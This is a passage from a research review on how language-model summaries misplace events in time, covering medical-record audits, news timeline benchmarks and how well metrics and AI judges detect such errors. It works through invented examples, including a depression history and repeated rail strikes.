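The judge flagged 262 errors in the 52 summaries, 257 of them about time. Annotators upheld only 39 of the 262, in 13 of the summaries (25%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 38%). Only five flags were not about time, so at least 34 of the upheld errors were about time. The judge's figures imply that the summaries placed about 6,700 events in time, so the upheld errors affected roughly 0.5% to 0.6% of them.

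This rate is probably too low, because it counts only errors that the judge flagged and annotators then confirmed. The judge missed 97% of the unsupported dates in the tags, so it may well have missed errors in the summaries too.

The judge also raised many false alarms. On one summary, at least 95 of its 100 flags were false. This may be partly because the scoring rules penalize harmless formatting, such as splitting events with the same date into separate groups.

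Zhang and colleagues recommend using the judge to rank summaries rather than to count errors, because summaries with more flags tended to have more upheld errors (a rank correlation of 0.77). However, this correlation partly follows from how errors were counted, since a summary with no flags could not have any upheld errors, and 34 of the 52 summaries had none.

The audit is also poorly suited to finding collapse errors. The model was instructed to omit most past medical history unless it had led to the admission or affected the stay. All undated events from before the admission share one label, so three undated episodes of depression would appear together under "before admission" with no record of the gaps between them. The summaries were also about two-thirds as long as the notes, whereas a one-page summary of ten years of notes would have to merge far more.

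### Records that cover several years

Few audits cover multi-year summaries, partly because most deployed systems don't produce such summaries. According to *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (2026), these systems mostly summarize single encounters, such as a clinic visit or a hospital stay. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check a summary of one encounter partly from memory, but checking a summary of ten years of care requires reading all the notes from that period.

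Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of longer histories in *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*. They found that models with long context windows could process more of a record but still struggled with how a patient's condition progressed over time. This finding concerns general performance and doesn't show what share of summaries join separate episodes.

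Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025), in *TIMER*, tested models on two sets of questions about multi-year medical records. The records span an average of about 3.5 years in TIMER-Bench and 10.7 years in MedAlign. The researchers report that models repeatedly used information from outside the requested period, misreported trends, and confused the order of events.

Llama 3.1 8B made the following errors:

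- Asked about a patient's weight over the past year, it described a rise to 68 kg between June and December 2021. The record continued to January 2023, when the patient weighed 64 kg, so the recent trend was downward.
- Asked whether a patient's hearing loss had improved, it answered that it had, although the record showed no improvement.
- Asked about a patient's growth from age 9 to 11, it gave a height measured at age 8 as the height at age 9.

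Any of these errors could appear in a summary, but Cui and colleagues don't say how often each type occurred. They report only overall scores from an AI judge, which marked 58% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correct on TIMER-Bench and 47% on MedAlign. After training on examples that required reasoning over time, the model scored 65% and 53%.

A test based on a long record may not cover the whole period. Physicians wrote the MedAlign questions, and 55% of those questions concern the last quarter of the patient's timeline. Questions written by a model concentrated on the beginning and end. Cui and colleagues measure where evidence falls by dividing the time since the start of the record by the record's length. If the invented record runs from March 2011 to April 2019, the woman's second episode of depression falls between 43% and 48% of the way through. Questions that focus on the two ends could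 easily miss it, along with the healthy periods on either side.

The closest thing to a measure of collapse errors comes from work on extraction rather than summarization. In *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 500 psychiatric discharge summaries from a hospital in Taiwan. One task was to count each patient's episodes of illness. The best model, a version of Mistral, gave exactly the right number for 62.4% of the summaries.

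Its average error across all the summaries was 0.428 episodes. Since 37.6% of its answers were wrong, the wrong ones were off by just over one episode on average. For the woman in the invented record, this would typically mean reporting two or four episodes instead of three.

An episode in this study ends with full or partial remission, so if the model misses a recovery, it can count two episodes as one. The model was somewhat worse at finding remissions or responses to treatment (F1 of 0.867) than at finding symptoms and episodes (0.925) or hospital stays (0.944). Chen and colleagues excluded records without a precise count, such as those that mention only "several episodes", from this part of the test. Those records are probably among the hardest to summarize faithfully.

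The 37.6% is not a collapse rate, because some of the wrong answers may be too high, and an answer that is too low may result from leaving out an episode rather than merging it with another. A summary can also give the wrong number of episodes without implying that the patient was ill throughout, and a model that can count three episodes might still write "depressed from 2011 to 2019". There appears to be no published count of collapse errors in summaries of multi-year medical records.

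### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The audits differ in what they count as well as in their models and sources.

| Audit | Model | Source and time covered | Who checked | Errors of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golchini and colleagues | GPT-4o | Notes from one earlier admission, 5,598 words on average | One physician per visit | Described but not counted; 99 visits in the main evaluation |
| Wrenn and colleagues | GPT-4o | One phone call about the past minutes or hours | Two residents per summary | Wrong sequence in 2 of 31 summaries; unsupported times in 7 of 31 |
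| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | One emergency visit, about 800 words | Two residents per summary | No separate count; at least 3 of 10 listed inaccuracies, from 100 summaries |
| Ganzinger and colleagues | Llama 3 | Structured data on medical history and one surgical stay | The research team | Wrong age in about a third of 25 summaries; wrong date of first presentation in half |
| Zhang and colleagues, tags | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One admission, 1,774 words on average | Annotators checked every event | 608 of 15,891 tagged events |
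| Zhang and colleagues, summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Corrected timelines of the same admissions | Annotators ruled on the judge's flags | 34 to 39 upheld errors, in at most 13 of 52 summaries |

An error rate can depend heavily on its denominator. In the same output, the 608 tagging errors affected 3.8% of events but 50 of the 52 notes (96%). Averaging the 3.8% with the 23% of phone calls whose summaries had unsupported times would mix a share of events with a share of summaries.

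Converting an error rate per event into a rate per summary requires knowing how errors cluster. The 39 upheld errors in the CliniCIRCA summaries average 0.75 per summary. If they had fallen at random, about half of the summaries would have contained at least one, but only a quarter did, because the errors were concentrated in a few difficult summaries. Multiplying the error rate per event by the number of events would therefore overestimate how many summaries contain an error.

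The measured error rate also depends on how the summaries are checked. Annotators who examine every event will find errors that a resident writing optional comments would leave out, and annotators who review only a judge's flags will find fewer still. A low rate may therefore reflect a less thorough check rather than a better model.

Even with a standard method of counting errors, these rates would not apply to a ten-year record, because the period a source covers limits which errors a summary can contain. A summary of a call about chest pain that began an hour ago cannot merge episodes of illness that were years apart. Finding no such errors in the 31 call summaries would therefore not help predict how often a model would make them when summarizing a decade of psychiatric notes.

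## Errors of time in summaries of news, stories and long conversations

Research on news summaries covers much longer periods than the medical audits do. The usual task is timeline summarization, where a system reads articles about one topic and lists dates with a sentence or two for each. One widely used dataset, Timeline17, has topics from 2005 to 2013. Its standard scores measure how closely a timeline resembles one from a news site, not whether the articles support it.

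### How timeline summarization works

As *Who's important?* (2025) describes, the system usually receives the articles and their publication dates, along with the number of dates to include and the number of sentences to write for each. It has to choose the dates and describe what happened on each.

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical method in *NTS-CoT*. A language model first reduces each article to one dated sentence. It then groups sentences that describe the same event, and each group is assigned the most common date among its sentences. A program ranks the dates by adding, with equal weight, the number of times the articles and their summaries mention the date and the number of sentences in its group. The model then writes a timeline entry for each of the top dates from the sentences in its group.

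This method favours dates that attract coverage. The first day of a strike usually makes more news than the months after it ends, so a timeline is likely to include when strikes start but leave out when some of them end. The method also gives each event a single date, so if the model wrongly groups articles about two separate strikes, the timeline leaves out the less reported one.

### What the usual scores measure

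Date F1 compares the system's dates with those in a reference timeline. If each has ten dates and they share six, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. An event dated one day late gets no credit, the same as one dated ten years late.

| System | Date F1, Timeline17 | Date F1, Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| SDF, a 2021 system that copies sentences | 0.553 | 0.302 |
| NTS-CoT with Llama 3 8B | 0.541 | 0.305 |
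| TimelineReasoner with QwQ-32B | 0.545 | 0.351 |

The first two rows come from Lyu and colleagues. The third comes from *TimelineReasoner* (Zhang, Li and Dou, 2026), whose system repeatedly searches for events missing from its draft. Crisis is a second news dataset, with 22 timelines of four crises. On Timeline17, neither language model system beats the 2021 system.

Many of the dates in a summary that don't match the reference could be correct dates of events that the reference leaves out, so a date F1 of 0.55 doesn't mean that 45% of the dates are wrong. Some Timeline17 topics have as many as five reference timelines, which may not all include the same dates.

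ROUGE scores the text of the entries by shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Martschat and Markert (2017), in *Improving ROUGE for Timeline Summarization*, objected that existing scores either ignored dates or required them to match exactly. Their date-aligned version can pair entries whose dates are close, with a penalty that grows with the gap between the dates. Gholipour Ghalandari and Ifrim (2020), in *Examining the State-of-the-Art in News Timeline Summarization*, use this score alongside date F1, as do most later studies.

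ROUGE scores can fall sharply when dates are taken into account. When Zhang, Li and Dou ran their system with DeepSeek-V3.2 on topics that required a web search, its ROUGE-1 was 0.378 with all the entries joined into one text, 0.149 with date alignment, and 0.141 when only entries with the same date could match. Part of the drop is probably unrelated to time, since common words have more chances to match in a long joined text.

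### A high-scoring timeline that hides two gaps

In this invented example, rail workers strike for one week in each of three years.

| Date | Reference | System |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2014 | Rail workers begin a strike over pay | Rail workers begin a strike over pay |
| 7 September 2016 | Rail workers begin a new strike over pay | Rail workers continue their strike over pay |
| 12 May 2019 | Rail workers begin a third strike over pay | Rail workers continue their strike over pay |

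The system's timeline makes a collapse error by describing a single strike that lasts more than five years. Its date F1 is a perfect 1.0. Its entries contain 21 words and the reference contains 23, with 17 in common, so its date-aligned ROUGE-1 is 0.77, about five times the 0.149 above.

A second system might write "Train staff walk out, demanding higher wages" for the first date and add "again" after "out" for the other two. This timeline is faithful and has the same perfect date F1, but its ROUGE-1 is zero because it shares no words with the reference.

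The reference gives no end dates, so only "begin", "new" and "third" show that the strikes were separate. A score that weights all words equally understates how much those three matter to the reader.

Date F1 can also give credit to an entry that gets the event wrong. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, an earlier system running on Llama 3 8B wrote that the US Senate voted on 12 February 1999 to convict President Clinton. The date is right, but the Senate acquitted him.

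Lyu and colleagues also had volunteers check summaries of 1,500 single articles, and 28.6% of the summaries contained material that the article contradicted or lacked. They don't say how many of the errors concerned time, or name the model that wrote these summaries, though their main experiments use Llama 3 8B. In a later comparison of finished timelines, the volunteers judged pairs of entries from two systems, but only where both systems had given the same date and the reference included it. This restriction excluded most wrong dates from the comparison.

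### Order and omission in EventSum

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *EventSum*, score the order of events directly. Their dataset covers 5,100 Chinese news events, with an average of 11.4 articles each and reference summaries averaging 161 characters. They call the score Temporal Recall and compute it in four steps:

1. A language model, GLM-4-9B, finds pairs of events in the reference summary that are adjacent in time and clearly in a "before" or "after" relation.
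2. A language model turns each relation into a sentence.
3. A smaller model, trained for this purpose, decides whether the system's summary implies that sentence.
4. The score is the percentage of the sentences that it implies.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. These five show the range:

| Model | Temporal Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.8 | 45.1 |
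| Qwen2-7B | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 47.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, longer-context version | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 15.3 | 48.2 |

The two measures rank these models very differently. The longer-context GLM-4-9B had the highest ROUGE-1 of all ten models but recovered fewer than a third of the relations.

The scoring model seems reliable for this narrow job. On 50 of Claude's summaries, it gave a Temporal Recall of 50.5, compared with 49.5 from human judges, and its decisions matched theirs 92.9% of the time. The labels it uses are less certain. In a sample check, 83% of the events met the standard, which required only 80% of an event's main relations to be right.

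The score counts omissions and inversions alike, so Claude's 56.8 doesn't mean that it reversed the other 43.2% of the relations. Suppose that in the reference, heavy rain came before a flood and the flood came before reconstruction. A summary that omits reconstruction gets one relation out of two, and so does a summary that inverts the second relation by putting reconstruction between the rain and the flood. A model could also reverse two events that the reference doesn't mention without lowering its score.

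Temporal Recall also ignores dates and durations. In Zhu and colleagues' example, about the 2023 floods in Hebei province, an article reports that all 2,895 transport reconstruction projects were complete by 30 June. The Chinese reference summary dates their completion to July 2024. That could be a small span error, but it does not affect the score because the order of events is unchanged.

Few of the events last long enough to test summaries that cover several years. About 64% last a day or less, and 13% last more than a month. Scores generally fell as the span grew, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to longer stories having more events and relations.

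### Questions and summaries in StreamBench

In *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep track of several news stories at once. Their benchmark, StreamBench, has 605 events from six stories, three from 2016 and three from 2024–25, including California's wildfires and South Korea's martial law crisis. The model receives a mix of articles on different topics from a seven-day window. It then answers multiple-choice questions about outcomes, the order of events and who currently holds a position, or summarizes the whole window.

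The table shows five of the models, with up to ten articles per event. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

| Model | Correct answers, 2016 | Correct answers, 2024–25 | Summary ROUGE-L, 2016 | Summary ROUGE-L, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.0% | 53.8% | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7% | 90.6% | 17.4 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.5% | 87.4% | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.1% | 91.0% | 13.3 | 14.8 |
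| Mistral Large 123B | 94.4% | 91.0% | 16.7 | 17.4 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. On the 2016 stories, the smallest of the five models had the highest ROUGE-L score and the fewest correct answers. A model can evidently match a reference's wording fairly well while understanding little of what happened.

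The three largest models did better on the 2016 stories than on the newer ones. They may have been answering partly from memory, since most of the newer events happened after their training data ended. An answer from memory could be correct without showing that the model got the timing from the articles. But the two smaller models did better on the newer stories, so differences between the stories probably matter too.

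The questions are imperfect. GPT-4o validated them, but three of the researchers agreed with its verdicts on only 81% to 83% of a sample of 108. Gaps of a few points between models are therefore hard to interpret.

To find out why models fail, Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with added notes that listed the people, places and results of each event. The effect depended on the type of question:

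- Accuracy on counting questions, such as how many ceasefire violations occurred, rose by 11.1 percentage points.
- Accuracy on questions about which of two events came first rose by 7.8 points.
- Models still got 21% of questions about the current state of affairs wrong, although the rate for Mistral Large was 4.3%.
- Accuracy on questions about the most recent update fell by 3.7 points.

When asked to name Israel's current deputy defence minister, one model chose someone from an earlier event. The notes helped models find the right events but did not help them decide which information was still current. A summary with the same mistake would present an outdated fact as current.

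The summaries have no separate score for time, so there is no comparable result for them. An AI judge rated their faithfulness, and the notes raised its ratings by 11.5% for large models and 5.8% for small ones, but that improvement could come from better names and numbers as easily as from better dates. The seven-day window also means that no single summary has to connect episodes that are months apart, even though a story may run for 23 months.

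### Training on temporal relations

If models misplace events because they reason poorly about time, training them to reason about it better should make their summaries more faithful. Song, Akhter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal reasoning for timeline summarisation in social media*, using posts from TalkLife, a peer support network. The summaries describe a user's mental health, including how it changed over time.

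A "teacher" model was first trained on 19,614 questions about the order of events in 30 news articles, using relations from NarrativeTime. A smaller "student" model, Phi-3-mini, then learned to imitate the teacher's internal activity and outputs while also training on 5,000 news timelines. The student then summarized 30 TalkLife timelines, and an automatic score measured how consistent each summary was with its timeline.

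| Setup | Factual consistency |
|---|---|
| Student of a Phi teacher trained on temporal relations | 0.438 |
| Student of a Llama 3 teacher trained on temporal relations | 0.424 |
| Phi with one worked example in the prompt | 0.412 |
| Llama 3 with a prompt alone | 0.372 |
| Student of a Llama 3 teacher with no extra training | 0.332 |
| Phi trained directly on temporal relations | 0.141 |

The fairest comparison is between the two students of Llama 3, because only the teacher's training differed. Training the teacher on temporal relations raised the student's score from 0.332 to 0.424. A third student, whose Llama 3 teacher had trained on news timelines instead, scored 0.330, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But one worked example in the prompt produced almost as large a gain with no training, and training Phi directly on the relations hurt its performance.

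It is also unclear whether the better summaries handled time better. Two psychology graduate students rated summaries from four models out of 5. For factual consistency, the student model of the trained Llama 3 averaged 3.83, compared with 3.58 for Llama 3 itself and 2.90 for untrained Phi. For usefulness in describing changes over time, the averages were 3.47, 3.42 and 2.97. The student model of the trained Phi also averaged 2.97 for this usefulness, the same as untrained Phi. If the training had worked by improving the treatment of time, this rating should have risen most, but it was only 0.05 higher for the student model of the trained Llama 3 than for Llama 3 itself. However, usefulness is not the same as accuracy, and 30 timelines is a small sample.

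The models also had an easier task than summarizing raw posts, because Song and colleagues gave them passages that people had already selected as relevant. A model that would miss a recovery between two bad periods when reading raw posts might therefore not have made that error in this test.

### Merging four Gospels into one account

*Narrative Consolidation* (Finger, Cortes and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of order by supplying the order of events. The four Gospels give overlapping accounts of the week that ends with Jesus's death and resurrection. The task is to merge them into one account that follows a chronology of 169 events. The systems copy passages from the Gospels, and none of them is a language model.

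Kendall's tau measures how closely the order of events in a summary matches the correct order. It is the number of pairs of events in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect order scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and a random order scores about 0.

One system chose sentences by how similar they were to the rest of the text and received no chronology. Its tau was 0.320, so about 34% of the pairs were in the wrong order, ignoring ties. For example, its output places the preparations for Jesus's entry into Jerusalem after his arrest. The other systems followed the chronology and copied one Gospel's version of each event, so their tau was 1 by design.

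| System | Kendall's tau | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sentences, no chronology | 0.320 | 0.887 | 0.206 |
| Chronology, random version of each event | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.813 |
| Chronology, longest version of each event | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.947 |

Supplying the order roughly quadrupled ROUGE-L even when the system picked versions at random, while ROUGE-1 barely changed. A summary can therefore contain almost all the right words and still put a third of its event pairs in the wrong order. ROUGE-L detected the disorder here only because the systems and the reference use nearly the same wording. In StreamBench, where models write their own sentences, ROUGE-L was higher for Llama 3.2 1B than for any of the three largest models on the older stories.

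These results don't show how often a language model would put the events of the Gospels out of order, or how much a chronology would help it. Finger and colleagues also supplied a correct chronology. ROUGE-L fell to 0.534 when they deleted half of its events, but they didn't test a chronology with events in the wrong order, which is the more likely problem if a model has to build one.

Kendall's tau also measures the order in which a summary presents events, so it would penalize a faithful summary that mentions a later event first but makes the true order clear. The reference chronology is a modern harmony of the Gospels rather than the order of any one Gospel, so a summary that faithfully followed one Gospel could score lower wherever the harmony differs from it.

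### Which errors each study could have seen

| Study | Time covered by each input | Collapse | Inversion | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and Dou, date F1 | A news topic, up to several years | No | Only through wrong dates | Only through wrong dates, mixed with different choices of event |
| Lyu and colleagues, check of article summaries | One article | Possible, but pooled with all other errors | Pooled | Pooled |
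| Zhu and colleagues, Temporal Recall | Mostly a day or less | No | Mixed with omissions | No |
| Lee and colleagues, questions | Seven days | No | Yes, in answers rather than summaries | No |
| Song and colleagues, human ratings | One user's posts between two dates | Possible, but pooled | Pooled | Pooled |
| Finger and colleagues, Kendall's tau | One week | No | Yes | No |

Only the Gospel study measures inversions separately in the text that a system produced, and no study measures collapses that way. In the two studies where people could have noticed a collapse, they recorded a general verdict or rating that doesn't show whether they noticed one.

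### How errors differ between genres

News articles carry publication dates, so phrases such as "yesterday" are easy to resolve. Later reports that replace earlier ones are a harder problem. In the Hebei example, one article gives nine deaths as of 1 August and another gives 29 as of 10 August. The first article supports the sentence "The floods killed nine people", but the second makes it out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that the older figure may also appear in more articles, which makes the newer one easier to miss.

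Stories often have few dates and tell events out of order. A model that relies on the order of the sentences will place a flashback too late, and a score based on the same order will count this mistake as correct. Annotators need to agree beforehand whether they are checking the order in which events happened or the order in which the story tells them. *LongNovel* leaves this unclear in its definition of a temporal error.

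Conversations and social media posts depend heavily on relative time. Suppose a man writes to a friend in March, "I stopped smoking last week", in June, "Smoking again, sadly", and in October, "Two weeks without one". The messages describe two attempts to stop, with a relapse between them. "He stopped smoking in March" is true but suggests that he never started again, while "He has not smoked since March" is a collapse error. He doesn't say in June when he started smoking again, so a faithful summary can say that he had relapsed by June but not that he relapsed in June.

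In a summary of a scientific paper, a change of tense can turn one past result into a general claim. "Patients who took the drug slept longer" describes the people in one trial, while "Patients who take the drug sleep longer" applies to patients at any time, including those who have yet to take it. The present-tense version goes far beyond what the trial found, but none of the three main error types covers the change, because the dates and the order of events are still correct.

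## Whether automatic metrics and AI judges detect errors of time

Automatic detectors check a summary against its source, without a reference timeline. Researchers have tested few of them on errors of time, and the results so far are poor.

### How the detectors work

Some detectors use entailment models, which estimate the probability that a passage entails a sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the passage is. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found that these models do badly on whole documents because they were trained on pairs of single sentences. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although the document didn't support the third sentence.

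SummaC compares every summary sentence with every document sentence, keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. In the same example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, and the 0.04 shows where the error is. A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole distribution of scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest.

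AlignScore works similarly but uses larger pieces of the source. It cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's best score and averages these scores, as *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes.

Scoring a claim by its best-matching passage works when a single passage can settle the claim. No single note can settle "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019", because the evidence about the gaps between episodes is spread across many notes. The faithful sentence "She had depressive episodes in 2011, 2014–15 and 2019" has the same problem, since no single note written at the time supports all three dates. Both sentences could get low scores, and the scores wouldn't show which was false.

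Question-answering detectors generate questions, answer them once from the source and once from the summary, and compare the answers. The question "Was she depressed in June 2013?" would expose the collapse error. But many of these detectors build their questions from the summary, which never mentions June 2013, so they are unlikely to generate that question.

Claim-splitting detectors such as FactScore use a language model to break a summary into short claims, check each claim against the source, and report the share that the source supports. An AI judge instead receives the whole source and summary, with instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. It can therefore, in principle, compare passages that are far apart.

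### How claim-splitting loses the order of events

The bad summary of the invented record read: "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019. After her divorce she began sertraline, which she took for two years." The table shows two ways to split this summary.

| Claims without relations | Verdict | Claims with relations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was depressed in 2011 | Supported | She was depressed from 2011 to 2019 | Contradicted |
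| She was depressed in 2019 | Supported | | |
| She divorced | Supported | She divorced | Supported |
| She began sertraline | Supported | She began sertraline after her divorce | Contradicted |
| She took sertraline for two years | Contradicted | She took sertraline for two years | Contradicted |

The summary scores 4 out of 5 (0.8) without the relations and 1 out of 4 (0.25) with them. The collapse and the inversion do not appear in the left-hand list because each depends on joining two facts that are separately true. The span error still appears there because it is contained in a single claim.

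The annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) address this by failing any split that loses a temporal or causal relation stated in the original sentence. That rule would preserve "after her divorce" but wouldn't help with "She divorced. She began sertraline", where no single sentence states the order.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested detectors on errors in the order of events. They started with 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, listed the events of each summary in order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, and was told to treat each new event as happening after the existing text. Annotators checked 200 of the reordered summaries and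 found that at least 96% had changed in meaning and at least 98% still contained the same events.

The scores below are AUC-ROC values in percent. AUC-ROC is the chance that a detector rates a correct summary above a reordered one, so guessing would give 50.

| Detector | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| FactScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 |
| SummaC, highest scores only | 51.6 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 54.0 |
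| SummaC-Conv | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 |

FactScore did no better than guessing. The same model scored 64.2 when it judged the whole summary, so splitting the text probably accounts for most of the difference. The judge was still weak, reaching only 68.8 even when the shuffle had reversed 80% to 90% of the pairs of events.

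DoveScore, a metric by Zheng and colleagues, tries to account for order. It separates claims about events from descriptions that don't depend on order, and checks each claim. It then compares the order of the correct events in the source and the summary, and lowers the score according to the share of pairs whose order differs. This improved on FactScore's result by almost 15 points, but on the judge's by only one. Order is the only aspect of time that DoveScore measures, so a summary that joined three episodes in the right order would lose no points.

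Temporal Recall, the score for news summaries, does check relations, but only those in a reference summary.

Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the correct summaries in a different narrative order, for instance with flashbacks, while keeping the meaning. The detectors gave the rewritten summaries scores similar to those of the originals. This is the right result, since the rewritten summaries are still faithful, but a detector that ignored order would produce it too.

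### Unstable scores on long documents

Small differences in score are hard to interpret when the source is long. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, edited summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers in seven ways, such as paraphrasing and replacing words with synonyms. The edits were meant to leave the summaries as faithful as before, so a good detector's scores should have stayed the same.

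All six detectors' scores shifted to some degree. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on the legal summaries when these were paraphrased, shortened further, or reworded with a logically equivalent negative. A hospital that compared two summaries by AlignScore could therefore mistake a difference in style for a difference in faithfulness.

Mujahid and colleagues also found the scores less reliable for claims that resemble many parts of the source. Claims about recurrent illness are like this, since dozens of notes may mention depression. Most of the detectors in this test received only the source passages most similar to each summary sentence. For "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019", such a search would favour notes about her depression. It could miss the notes from 2013, when she was well, because they might not mention depression.

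### Sustained events in dementia sensor data

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares SummaC and AlignScore with a direct check on events of a minimum length. The data came from devices and sensors in the homes of 56 people with dementia, and the models summarized 100 patient-days, each of which is one day of data from one person.

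A program used fixed rules to find the events. It recorded an abnormality when a vital sign left its normal range, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140 mmHg, and a duration event when the sign stayed out of range for at least 30 minutes. A summary got credit for an event if it named the vital sign and explicitly called it abnormal. Recall is the share of events for which the summary got credit.

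| Input | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Raw readings | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Raw readings | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Raw readings | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
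| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Gemini's summaries had the highest recall but the lowest AlignScore, even though five of the other setups missed every duration event. Four of those five also scored higher than Gemini on SummaC.

SummaC and AlignScore measure whether the source supports what a summary states, while recall measures what the summary leaves out. A summary that never mentions two hours of high blood pressure can be faithful in every sentence, and a high SummaC score for it would then be correct. Shukla and colleagues conclude that standard metrics can substantially overestimate clinical reliability, which is true of SummaC if it is read as a measure of completeness.

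The 100% recall for duration may also be based on very few events. Shukla and colleagues don't report the number of duration events, but every duration recall in the table is a multiple of 20%, which is consistent with as few as five events. With five events, the 95% confidence interval for a recall of 100% runs from about 57% to 100%, and the difference between 40% and 60% is a single event.

Differences between the prompts probably widened the gaps in recall. The prompt for plots instructed Gemini to name the vital sign exactly and describe it as "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low", the kind of wording that earned credit. The prompt for raw readings contained no normal ranges and no question about how long an abnormality lasted.

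Two of the summaries contain misstatements that recall handles badly. One said that blood pressure "remained within normal limits" on a day when the systolic reading reached 177. Recall counts this as a missed event, just as if the summary had not mentioned blood pressure. The other reported a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30, but the pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still high at 17:55. This is a span error, but the summary called the pressure abnormally high, so the published matching rule would give it credit for the abnormality.

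The second case also shows how a rule can make the reference itself collapse separate episodes into one. The paper lists only some of that day's high readings, and the list has none between 14:36 and 17:18. If nobody took a reading in between, the pressure could have returned to normal for two hours, and calling it one sustained episode would be a guess. The guess matters little over a single day, but the same rule applied to yearly check-ups could record three separate illnesses as one.

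### Swapped events in summaries of novels

*LongNovel* tests AI judges on far longer sources and includes errors in the order of events. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English books. The passages come in four lengths, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors.

Some of the faulty summaries are natural: a model made the errors while trying to summarize correctly, and other models then identified them. The rest are planted: a model rewrote a correct summary to introduce errors of eight types, which are wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships between people, reversed meanings, altered events, changed order, false causes and invented events. At 100,000 tokens, 20 of the 50 faulty summaries are planted.

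To plant an ordering error, the model checks that the summary contains at least two events in sequence. It then swaps two key events and keeps the rest of the content and the style consistent. For example, it might change "She took sertraline for a year, stopping before her divorce" to "After her divorce, she took sertraline for a year".

Each judge received the passage, the summary and a description of the eight types, and scored the summary from 0 to 5. A score below 3 counted as flagging it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries flagged and the share of correct ones passed, so guessing gives 0.5. These are results at 100,000 tokens:

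| Judge | Faulty summaries flagged | Correct summaries passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 82% | 84% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on *LongNovel* | 50% | 94% | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 36% | 98% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 84% | 0.58 |

The best result, 0.83, comes from only 100 summaries, so its 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 0.90. It also covers all eight types of error together. A judge can flag a summary for a wrong name and miss that two events are in the wrong order.

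The appendix separates the types of error by checking whether a judge's explanation identified the labelled error. Errors of order and cause were generally the hardest to detect. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.81% of the numerical errors but only 36.25% of the errors of order. The lower figure is consistent with 29 of 80 errors, which would give a 95% interval of about 27% to 47%. An auditor who relied on this judge would miss most errors of order, even though the judge flags 78% of faulty summaries.

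The rules for human annotators may also exclude many of the inversions that matter in a medical record. Under these rules, merging one person's actions into a single sentence isn't an error, but reversing the actions of different people is. "After her divorce she began sertraline" describes one person in one sentence, so an annotator could reasonably not mark it as an error even if the order is wrong.

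*LongNovel* also comes close to planting collapse errors. Its English prompt for altered events gives the model four options, including merging events from different times and places. The results group these mergers with changed verbs and changed outcomes, so they don't show how often judges caught the mergers.

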